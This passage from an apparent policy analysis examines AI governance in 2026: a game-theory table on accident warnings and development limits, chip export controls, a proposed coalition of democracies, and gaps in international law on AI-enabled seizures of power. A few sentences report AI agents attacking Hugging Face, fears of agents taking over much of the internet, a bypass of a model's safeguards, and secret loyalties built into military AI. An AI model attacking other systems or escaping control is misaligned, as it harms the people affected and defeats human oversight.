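A table from game theory can explain this pattern. Each government decides whether to warn the other about accidents, and whether to limit its own most powerful AI. Each pair of numbers gives the result for the United States first and China second, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are invented to show how each side might rank the outcomes.

| Who does it | Warning about AI accidents | Limiting one's own most powerful AI |
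|---|---|---|
| Both | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Only the United States | 1, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Only China | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China warns about accidents, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by warning too and 2 by staying silent. If China stays silent, the United States gets 1 by warning and 0 by staying silent, because China is less likely to retaliate for an accident that the United States has explained. China faces the same choice, so both countries warn, and neither needs inspectors to make the other do it.

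Limits on AI, by contrast, create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. If China limits its AI, the United States gets 2 by doing the same and 3 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by limiting its AI and 1 by racing. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both limited their AI.

Verification can change the result. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating country with probability *p*, and the other country then drops its own limits at once, which leaves both with 1. Cheating is then worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 3 − 2*p*, on average. Keeping the promise is worth 2, so it is the better choice when *p* is above one half. Inspectors could probably catch more than half of violations of missile limits, but probably not of a rule about who may give orders to a military model. Even good inspections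 help only if each side expects the other to take part, since a country that limits itself alone still loses.

These numbers may not fit real governments. A government might stay silent about an accident that would reveal a secret weapons programme or embarrass a favoured company, and the numbers in the left-hand column would then become more like those in the right. The table also assumes that each country has a single interest. That is reasonable for accidents, which hurt almost everybody, but wrong for a seizure of power. A president who wants to escape the courts loses from a rule that prevents it, even if China's leader accepts the same rule and inspectors check both perfectly.

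Fear of a coup in the other country might still give the American and Chinese governments a narrow reason to cooperate, because nobody outside that country would know who controlled its nuclear weapons and military AI. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters cut off Mikhail Gorbachev's communications and took away the briefcase he needed to authorise a nuclear strike. The two governments could start by discussing how each prevents one person from misusing military AI, and neither would have to praise the other's political system.

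### The calls to slow down

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that three heads of leading AI companies said in September 2026 that AI development needed to slow: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. They spoke after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should keep training models, but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm that it is. Amodei came to this view because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the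 risk of something going seriously wrong.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, including to its training processes. Anthropic committed itself to this, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
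3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

The evaluators could help most against concentration of power. With offices, badges and company laptops, they would be much more likely than auditors who visit once a year to notice a chief executive's private version of a model. They would need to be told to look for it, because Amodei's essay describes their job as checking safety practices, incidents and alignment.

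A company can admit evaluators on its own, but it can't safely slow down alone because a competitor could overtake it and win its customers. If the leading companies agreed to slow down, they might break American competition law, so Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support. Altman replied that companies could start on safety without waiting for new laws or an exemption. That is true of testing, but less true of an agreement to slow down.

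The exemption could make company dominance more likely, because companies that can lawfully agree on the pace of research could also use the agreement to keep newcomers out. A regulator who set the limit could prevent that, but a government could use this power to favour loyal companies, as it could with Bengio's proposed licences. Any such limit should be public and apply equally to every developer above a set size, and a court should be able to review exceptions.

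The American government has little reason to slow its companies while China's continue. Amodei therefore ranks possible global agreements by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons resembles an accident warning in the payoff table, because almost nobody gains when AI helps terrorists in another country, whereas a speed limit would require each state to restrain its own power.

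Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would cause a country to lose little strategic advantage, and he compares it to Cold War caps on missiles. One weakness of the comparison is that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first caps in 1972, once their arsenals were roughly equal. If America were instead six months ahead in AI and both countries halved their speed, China would need a year, rather than six months, to reach America's current level. The gap in ability would be the same, but because China would be behind for longer, a Chinese leader might see the agreement as a way to preserve American dominance.

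A limit that applied only above a certain level of capability would let China catch up, which would suit Beijing and alarm Washington. The two might find a compromise more easily if they thought they were nearly equal. Huxiu cites figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index in which people preferred the best American chatbot to the best Chinese one only about 55% of the time. But chatbot preferences are a poor guide to military strength, and Bessent thinks China is many years behind in chips.

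If both countries slowed down, legislatures and courts would have more time to write rules for military AI and to find out which companies and officials already control the strongest models, though the plan doesn't require them to use the time that way. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where a ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be much easier to add to the incident channel than a limit on the pace of AI development.

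## Chip export controls and a coalition of democracies

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips, mainly to slow China down. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies built partly on such controls. Members would share chips with one another, deny them to adversaries and refuse to use AI for repression.

A government that used AI against its own people could then lose its supply of chips, a heavier penalty than the Council of Europe treaty or any of the voluntary declarations provides. But the United States would have most of the power to impose that penalty. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the American government ordered Anthropic to block all foreigners, including people in allied countries, from using its best models.

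### The argument for a democratic lead

Amodei makes the case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It rests on five premises:

1. AI will soon be the main source of military and economic power. Amodei imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million of them on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, and so on.
2. A short lead could be decisive. A country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.
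3. AI could make repression deeper and perhaps permanent, so it matters more than before that the strongest countries are democracies.
4. Democracies control the supply chain for advanced AI and can withhold it. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the best chips, and South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory.
5. If membership is valuable enough, other countries will accept the coalition's standards in order to join.

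The value of a lead is the least certain of these. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead must cover, how large it must be and how long it must last. Factories, energy and minerals matter too. China makes most of the world's small drones, for example, and better American software alone would not change that.

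The premise about repression is easier to accept, but it is a reason to favour democracies only while they remain democratic. Amodei seems aware of this, since he worries that AI cannot safely be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies" and makes restraint at home a condition of membership in the coalition.

### The terms of membership

Members would freely share chips and the machines that make them. They would adopt compatible safety tests, so that a company could meet one set of standards. Their police and intelligence services would work together against terrorists who use AI. To defend one another, members would build enough cyberdefences, drones and secure computing power for the whole group. Amodei adds economic benefits, such as faster joint approval of new drugs, and cooperation if AI causes mass unemployment.

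The condition on repression matters most for preventing a seizure of power within a state. Each member would need safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States, including court oversight of autonomous weapons and a ban on their domestic use. Governments could no longer buy personal data in bulk to analyse their own citizens. Anyone facing prosecution or other hostile government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that case. For example, a judge removed from office because of an automated loyalty score could use such AI to contest the removal.

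Amodei also says that each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, which is hard to reconcile with a rule about how governments treat their citizens. Membership is voluntary, and a government may leave if it dislikes the terms, but a country whose hospitals and army run on the coalition's chips would find it very hard to leave.

### How chip controls work

A company that wants to export a restricted chip must first get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. American law also covers many chips made abroad with American technology, including those TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan.

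BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800.

Companies design products to stay within such limits. After the first broad controls in October 2022, Nvidia sold China versions of its chips with slower connections between them. A year later BIS changed the thresholds to close this and other gaps, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes.

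In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have given 18 allies and partners easy access to chips and capped sales to most other countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Poland was not among the 18, even though it belongs to both NATO and the European Union. Allies and companies protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

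### The current rules on China

President Trump's administration has since loosened one part of the controls and tightened another. BIS's January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), ended the presumption that officials would deny licenses to export H200s to China. Officials now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed.

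The seller must show that the exports will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. Sales of a given chip to China cannot exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers have received 800,000 units of a chip, the seller could send up to 400,000 to China, so the cap still allows a very large supply.

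The United States tightened its controls on 19 November 2026, when a rule on remote access took effect. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in other countries' data centres instead of buying them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP) to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H200s, far fewer than a company needs to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

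| Transaction | Rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Selling H200s to a buyer in China | Officials review each case |
| Selling more powerful chips to a buyer in China | Officials presume refusal |
| Selling H200s to a Chinese company's data centre in another country | Officials presume refusal |
| Supplying a foreign data centre that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Seller needs a licence |
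| Selling advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Seller needs a licence, unless the buyer is American |

As a result, a Chinese company may now find it easier to get H200 chips for Shanghai than for its subsidiary in Malaysia.

The two rules reflect a split within the administration over chip sales, reported in Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of BIS pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. BIS's press release for the November rule (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Allies that joined a coalition to deny China chips would have to follow a US policy that is still unsettled.

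### Smuggling, and what the controls achieve

Many restricted chips have reached China anyway. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that these chips draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip uses 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips.

The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips. Some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). American lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*).

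The remote-access rule depends on what the seller knows, and a shell company can hide who the real customer is. A Chinese developer could also rent 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected data centres and stay under the threshold at each. Training a single large model that way would be difficult, but running a finished model for customers would not. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to train their models at home and run them abroad. It also counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, so the rule is already changing what companies do.

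It is harder to tell whether the controls have held back Chinese AI. Amodei calls them a major contributor to the American lead, but the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and it outranked most American models, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models, He's Against Selling Chips* (2026). Anthropic had accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of improper distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. If the accusation is right, part of Kimi K3's ability came from American models, and chip controls could not have prevented that.

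Countries with equally capable models can also differ in how many copies they can run. A country with five times as many chips can put five times as many AI agents to work. The UN's scientific panel found a gap of that size between the United States and China in the largest known clusters. Export controls have probably limited the quantity of Chinese AI more than its quality, though American companies have also invested more, and the count may miss smuggled chips. Quantity matters a great deal if Amodei is right about armies of artificial experts, but much less for a ruler who wants to monitor a few thousand judges and officers.

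### Anthropic's interest in the proposal

Anthropic stands to gain from much of this. Chip controls weaken its Chinese competitors, and mandatory testing costs a large company with its own safety staff relatively little. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Within days, two scholars made that argument in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They also argued that the essay advertised the company's safety record before a possible sale of shares, and that its stance on China may have been meant to repair relations with the Trump administration.

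Chinese state media were harsher. The title of People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) gives the official line. As a state newspaper, People's Daily also has an obvious interest in the issue.

Some of the proposals would cost Anthropic money. Amodei wants the government to be able to block his own company's models, and a divided market would shrink Anthropic's sales because it sells worldwide. His interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, especially on whether the controls work, since there is little of it, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The proposal doesn't fully address company dominance, since a few American companies would supply the whole coalition while its rules kept out their strongest foreign rivals. Amodei offers regulation and better corporate governance as checks, but no limit on any one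 company's share of the coalition's AI.

### What happens when the leading member acts alone

The American order of 12 June 2026 covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable models. It barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for all customers to comply. The government's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the method exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

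Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test those safeguards before release, but this gave Britain no say in the decision. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access returned on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI to limit a new model to vetted partners.

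Nothing suggests that Washington meant to pressure its allies. But it could use the same power during a trade dispute, and an ally that relied on an American model to run its tax system or air defences would have to consider that. A coalition can therefore protect its members from domination by China while making them dependent on the United States.

Amodei would probably reply that depending on a democracy is much better than submitting to an autocracy. NATO members rely on American weapons and still hold free elections and criticise American presidents. This is a fair point, and it is probably enough for most of them to prefer the democratic side, but it doesn't determine the terms on which they should join the coalition.

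The coalition's founding agreement could let the United States suspend a member's access in an emergency, but the suspension would lapse after a week unless most other members approved it. Under that rule, the June order would have needed their approval to last as long as it did. Members could also keep chips and copies of important models in their own territory. The United States might refuse because it would lose some control over its technology. An ally with weak security might also let a model leak.

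### Who counts as a democracy

A coalition of democracies needs a test for membership, and the best-known measures of democracy give conflicting results. In recent years the V-Dem Institute in Sweden has classed India as an electoral autocracy, the American group Freedom House has rated it partly free, and the Economist Intelligence Unit has called it a flawed democracy. Excluding India would leave out more than a sixth of the world's people, but if it were admitted, other governments would conclude that the test is flexible.

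Current American chip export policy doesn't depend on whether a country is a democracy. In November 2025 the United States approved large chip sales to state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies. A year later it imposed new licence requirements on Brazil, a democracy, because it feared chips sold there would end up elsewhere.

The harder problem is backsliding, when an elected government gradually dismantles the checks on its own power. The European Union can suspend a member country's voting rights, but only if all the other member governments agree that the country is seriously and persistently breaching the union's values. The European Parliament triggered this procedure against Hungary in 2018. Poland's government, which faced proceedings of its own, promised to protect Hungary, and each could block a finding against the other. The EU had more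 success in 2022, when it froze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds under a law that does not require unanimity.

NATO is a less encouraging precedent. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found the alliance in 1949, and Greece remained a member after army officers took power there in 1967. Both were useful against the Soviet Union. An AI coalition would also be tempted to tolerate undemocratic members, because some members control parts of the supply chain that nobody else can replace. If South Korea's president had succeeded in imposing martial law in December 2024, expelling the country would have cut the other members off from most of their memory chips.

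A workable rule would copy the EU's funding law. It would name specific acts, such as postponing a required election or defying the highest court, and let a large majority of members act without the accused government's vote. The coalition could first penalise a government by stopping deliveries of new chips and blocking its access to models in other members' data centres, while still sharing warnings about AI accidents. The coalition could not recall chips it had already delivered, so a leader who stocked up first would keep a working supply for years.

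Such a rule would not easily restrain the United States, because the other members could not expel the country that designs most of the chips and builds most of the models. It's also unclear whether the American government would accept the condition on repression, given its earlier dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons (recounted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*). If an American president used AI to escape the limits set by Congress and the courts, that president would largely control the coalition's chips, intelligence and defence arrangements.

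### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state arms to protect itself, a rival can't tell whether that state plans to attack, and the rival arms too, which leaves both less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and the same weapons serve both purposes. AI may meet both conditions. An agent that finds software flaws so that its owner can fix them can also find flaws in an enemy's power grid.

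To Chinese leaders, a coalition that withholds chips while building drones looks like preparation to dominate China. If they believe Amodei's comparison to Marines and swordsmen, they have strong reason to avoid falling behind. They could invest heavily in their own chips, smuggle more foreign ones and spend less time testing new models. In the worst case, they might move against Taiwan before the gap grew too wide. Amadori objects in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that if democracies band together to get ahead, everybody will still race and cut corners on safety.

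China has already retaliated. In September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms, and within two weeks China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that the chip and weapons industries need. That November, both governments suspended these measures for a year, so this kind of escalation can be reversed.

Defenders of the controls can reply that the controls did not start the race. In 2017, five years before the first broad chip controls, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. A lead could also allow more caution, since a coalition a year ahead could spend six months on extra testing and still be in front. But companies inside the coalition also compete with one another, and that competition might use up the lead. Amodei addressed part of this problem in September, when he called for democracies to agree on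 limits to the pace of development and then seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

Amodei's tone may make agreements with China harder to reach. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a grave danger. The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, though the study did not cover political leaders. Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to an earlier Amodei essay, supports export controls but not the "aggressively adversarial framing". Governments could keep the controls and drop the rhetoric, but China would still object to the controls.

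The terms of membership are a deeper obstacle. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join, but China's ruling party would first have to give up methods it uses to stay in power. Chinese leaders may see the invitation as a demand to change their political system.

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) argues that such a coalition is too narrow. A virus made with AI would spread across the coalition's borders, and a closed group cannot see what happens outside it or claim the consent of those it excludes. Ryan points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which provided for inspectors and included rivals as well as friends, and wants a UN process to design verification methods. He admits that this is hard. Talks on inspections for biological weapons collapsed in 2001 after almost a decade, when the United States rejected the draft.

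During the Cold War, the United States kept its alliances and still negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Soviet Union, which suggests that governments can maintain a coalition while reaching agreements with its rivals. The treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power if they accepted inspections. A similar bargain on AI could offer chips to any country, democratic or not, that let inspectors check how it used them. This would do more than a closed coalition to ease the AI race, but less to limit repression, because an autocracy could pass an inspection for biological weapons research and still use its chips to watch its citizens.

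### Pooling by middle powers

Middle powers are states with significant economic or diplomatic influence that do not lead in frontier AI, such as Canada, France, Japan and Brazil. They could pool their resources to avoid depending on the United States or China. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned that those without a seat at the table would end up on the menu, and urged middle powers to act together.

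Democracies that rely on American AI would be much less vulnerable to a threat to cut them off if they had a fallback that could run hospitals, tax offices and ports, even if it did not match the best American models. Several governments could share data centres, pay for the upkeep of an open-weight model and buy from American companies as a single customer. If they spread the data centres over several countries, a leader who seized power in one country would control only the data centres there, and the other governments could shut that country's government out of the rest.

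The scale is a problem. In April 2025 the European Commission announced plans for up to five very large AI data centres, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. Even all five together would hold fewer chips than SemiAnalysis's estimate implies have reached China despite the controls. Most of the EU's chips would probably come from Nvidia, so it would still need American permission to replace them. Governments also like to have expensive projects on their own territory, and if France or Japan paid for a pool, that country might dominate it instead.

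Middle powers have leverage through Dutch chipmaking machines, Japanese chemicals and Korean memory chips, but they would find it hard to use as a threat. The Dutch machines, made by ASML, contain American parts, which gives the US government a say over their export, and Japan and South Korea rely on American troops for their defence. Refusing to supply the United States would hurt everyone involved, so it makes more sense as a deterrent against a sudden cut-off than as a first step.

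The same leverage is much more useful in a negotiation over Amodei's coalition, because the United States cannot keep advanced chips from China without Dutch, Japanese and Korean help. Middle powers that formed a pool first could ask for chips on their own soil, a vote on suspensions, and a backsliding rule that applies to every member. Their position would be weaker once their governments and armies depended on American AI.

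## Proposals to outlaw AI-enabled seizures of power

No international court can try a leader simply for using AI to take over a country. In January 2026, Dario Amodei proposed an international taboo against the worst uses of AI for repression and suggested treating some of them as crimes against humanity. Existing law covers a takeover that involves killing or imprisoning people on a large scale, but not one in which a leader uses AI to escape the control of courts and parliament without physically harming anyone.

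The closest precedents are the rules under which the African Union (AU) and the Organization of American States (OAS) suspend governments that come to power in a coup. These rules have probably deterred some coups, but they have rarely restrained elected leaders who remove the checks on their power one at a time.

### The proposed taboo

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes four tools that a ruler could use to seize or keep power: fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice from AI. He wants democracies to ban the worst abuses at home first, then use that example to build a norm abroad. He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "entirely illegitimate". He calls for safeguards on autonomous weapons and strategic advice because they also help democracies defend themselves.

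Amodei argues that large-scale surveillance, mass propaganda and certain offensive uses of autonomous weapons should "in some cases" count as crimes against humanity, but he does not specify which cases.

A taboo can work through shared expectations alone, whereas prosecuting a crime requires a precise definition, a court with jurisdiction and a defendant in custody. Outlawing AI-enabled seizures of power could strengthen the taboo against them, but it could also weaken the taboo if judges repeatedly ruled that the law did not cover the cases prosecutors brought.

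The essay also considers a stronger position, that powerful AI will make autocracy itself unacceptable, much as the industrial revolution made feudalism unworkable. A rule based on that position would condemn China's government whatever it did with AI, so China would have no reason to accept it. Governments are more likely to accept a ban on specific acts, because they could comply without giving up power.

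### What counts as a crime against humanity

The Rome Statute is the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC). Under its Article 7, a prosecutor has to prove five things:

1. **A listed act.** The list includes murder, imprisonment, torture, persecution, enforced disappearance, and "other inhumane acts" that cause great suffering or serious injury.
2. **An attack on civilians.** This means a course of conduct involving many such acts. It need not be a military attack.
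3. **A policy.** A state or organisation must actively promote or encourage the attack.
4. **Scale.** The attack must be widespread or systematic.
5. **Knowledge.** The accused must know that their conduct is part of the attack, though not every detail of the plan.

The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes*, a guide for its judges, says that Article 7 must be interpreted strictly. So the judges could not add a new act to the article's list of crimes against humanity just because AI had made that act more dangerous.

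In December 2025, however, the ICC's prosecutor published a policy on crimes committed or assisted by digital means. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the policy affirms that the Rome Statute applies fully in cyberspace. CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* adds that it creates no new crimes and does not expand the court's jurisdiction.

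Article 7 could apply to the head of an AI company as well as a head of state, because the policy behind an attack can come from an organisation. The court tries only individuals, so it could not convict the company itself. Amodei suggests that companies make public commitments, such as promising not to stockpile military hardware or let one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

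### Surveillance, propaganda and drones under existing law

Suppose a government uses AI to read everyone's messages and draws up a list of two million people who disagree with it. Article 7 of the Rome Statute doesn't include making such a list, and the closest act it does include is persecution, which means severely depriving people of fundamental rights because of their group's identity, including its politics. A court might find that reading all their private messages was severe enough. But persecution counts only in connection with another act in Article 7 or another crime within the court's jurisdiction, so it would not cover a government that just keeps the list.

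Now suppose the police use the list to imprison 20,000 people without trial. Imprisonment is a listed act, so the prosecutor can charge persecution as well, and the surveillance becomes part of the case. An official who ran the system but arrested nobody might still be guilty, if they knew what the list was for and meant to help. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives a similar example of a government watching an ethnic or religious community to persecute it.

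This leaves a gap, because a ruler whose surveillance frightens nearly everyone into silence needs few arrests. More effective surveillance may therefore make the ruler harder to prosecute.

Propaganda is harder still to fit into Article 7. Amodei fears that an AI companion could in effect brainwash someone it had known for years. To count as an "other inhumane act", such manipulation would have to cause great suffering or serious injury to mental or physical health. Driving many people to breakdown might qualify, but making them contented and loyal would not. Direct and public incitement to genocide is already a crime, whether a person or a chatbot writes the words, but outlawing most other mass propaganda would require an amendment.

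Killing with autonomous weapons is the easiest case. A president who sends drones to shoot protesters in several cities is responsible for murder, even if the drones select the individual victims. A single massacre may be enough to count as a crime against humanity. In 2009 soldiers in Guinea killed at least 156 people at a rally in a stadium, and in 2024 a Guinean court convicted the former junta leader, Moussa Dadis Camara, of crimes against humanity.

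The president could claim that the drones malfunctioned. Prosecutors usually have to prove intent and knowledge, though judges can infer both from the circumstances. The International Criminal Court Bar Association warned that a draft of the prosecutor's policy did not adequately address responsibility for semi-autonomous or opaque AI. Orders, test results and tamper-proof logs would help show what the president expected the drones to do.

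| Use of AI | Does Article 7 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Listing a government's critics | Probably not, without a connected crime |
| Using the list to imprison thousands without trial | Yes |
| Mass propaganda that makes people loyal but causes no serious injury | No |
| Killing protesters with drones on a large scale | Yes |
| Surrounding parliament with drones so that members cannot enter | No, if nobody suffers serious harm |
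| Building a secret loyalty into military AI | No |

The gaps in the law include the acts most typical of an AI-enabled coup, which might need little violence if well planned. In that case, the law would apply only if the new ruler started killing or imprisoning opponents.

The Rome Statute also covers dominance over other states when it involves armed force. The crime of aggression applies to people who control or direct a state's political or military action and use that power to attack another state in clear violation of the UN Charter. Dictating terms to another country by threatening to cut off its AI services would not be a crime under the statute.

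### What new law could add

A small change to Article 7 of the Rome Statute would let prosecutors charge persecution without a connected crime. They could then charge officials for compiling a list of two million critics before any arrests began. Many democracies would resist because their own intelligence agencies collect data in bulk, and they would not want foreign judges to decide when that collection is severe enough to count as persecution.

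Amending the statute is also unlikely to restrain an ambitious leader. An amendment to the list of crimes needs the support of two-thirds of members if they cannot reach consensus. Once adopted, it binds only the members that accept it, so a leader who planned to break the new rule could decline to accept it. The ICC has about 120 member states, and the United States, China, Russia and India are not among them. The UN Security Council can refer crimes in non-member countries to the court, but any permanent member of the council can veto a referral.

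The Malabo Protocol, a treaty African governments adopted in 2014, would make "unconstitutional change of government" a crime that a planned African court could try. The crime includes coups and an incumbent's refusal to leave office after losing an election. The protocol needs 15 ratifications to take effect and has received very few. It also gives serving heads of state immunity, so the court could not try someone who seized the presidency until they left office.

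Governments have a better opportunity in 2028 and 2029, when the UN will hold a conference to negotiate a separate treaty on crimes against humanity. The draft copies most of Article 7 of the Rome Statute, but it would require each member to punish these crimes in its own courts. The United States could therefore join without accepting the ICC's jurisdiction. Governments could use the talks to make persecution a crime by itself, or at least confirm that running an AI system that selects people for unlawful imprisonment counts as taking part in the crime.

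### How the African Union and the OAS respond to coups

The African Union's founding treaty bars governments that come to power unconstitutionally from taking part in its activities. A charter that its members adopted in 2007 lists five triggers for penalties:

- a coup against an elected government
- an intervention by mercenaries
- a takeover by rebels
- an incumbent's refusal to give up power after losing a free and fair election
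- a change to the constitution or laws that infringes on democratic changes of government

A council of 15 member states decides whether to suspend the country. The charter also bars the people responsible for a takeover from standing in the election held to restore democracy.

The Organization of American States has a similar charter from 2001. It covers both an "unconstitutional interruption" of democracy, such as a coup, and an "unconstitutional alteration" that seriously damages it. Two-thirds of the members must vote to suspend a country. They have suspended only Honduras under this charter, after soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country in 2009. The organisation readmitted Honduras in 2011, though Zelaya never regained the presidency.

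A suspended government loses its seat and vote, but it often suffers more when aid donors stop payments or neighbours close their borders.

### Whether the rules reduce coups

Coup attempts in Africa fell after the rules appeared, from an average of about four a year between 1960 and 2000 to about two a year over the following two decades, according to a count by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. The decline alone is weak evidence that the rules worked, because the Cold War had also ended, many African countries had begun to hold elections, and foreign powers had less reason to sponsor coups.

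Powell, Trace Lasley and Rebecca Schiel tried to separate these causes in *Combating Coups d'État in Africa* (2016), a statistical study covering 1950 to 2014. They concluded that the African Union's rules had been a meaningful deterrent. This is useful evidence, but every African country came under the rules at about the same time, so there is no similar group of countries without them to compare against.

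International pressure also seems to affect what happens after a coup. In *Coups and Democracy* (2014), Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found that most successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, while most later ones led to competitive elections within five years. They link the change to foreign governments that made aid depend on elections. The change was largest in the countries that relied most on aid, which suggests that a penalty works best on a government that cannot replace what it loses.

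The rules have worked best when people inside the country also resisted. In December 2016 Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled the Gambia for 22 years, lost an election and refused to leave office. ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, sent troops across the border, and the head of the Gambian army said his soldiers would not fight them. Jammeh left the country within days. If he had commanded an army of obedient drones, his soldiers' refusal to fight would not have put pressure on him to leave.

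### The African coups since 2020

Between August 2020 and the end of 2025, soldiers took power ten times in eight African countries: Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. The African Union suspended all eight. The only ousted civilian leader to return to office was Sudan's, and he resigned six weeks later.

When President Idriss Déby of Chad died in April 2021, a military council ignored the constitution and installed his son Mahamat. The African Union made an exception for Chad, whose army was an important partner against armed Islamist groups in the region, and did not suspend it. Mahamat Déby won a presidential election in 2024.

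The African Union's response to the coup in Gabon showed another weakness. General Brice Oligui Nguema led the coup in August 2023 and won an election in April 2025 with more than 90% of the vote. The African Union then lifted Gabon's suspension, despite its rule against letting coup leaders stand. If holding an election is enough to end the penalties, a coup leader can escape them and keep power by making sure he wins. AI could help him do so by monitoring rivals and producing personalised propaganda.

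Threats of stronger action also failed. After the coup in Niger in July 2023, ECOWAS imposed severe sanctions and threatened to invade, but it never did, and the soldiers stayed in power. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger formed their own alliance, turned to Russia for military help, and left ECOWAS in January 2025. A government that lost access to American AI could likewise turn to China, so restrictions on AI supplies would be far more effective if the United States and China both applied them.

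These failures don't prove that the rules are useless. Nobody can count the officers who considered a coup and decided against it, and the ten takeovers happened in countries with other serious problems, including war, poverty and unpopular governments. But each leader who keeps power after a suspension gives future plotters a reason to expect that they would keep it too.

### Leaders who take power gradually

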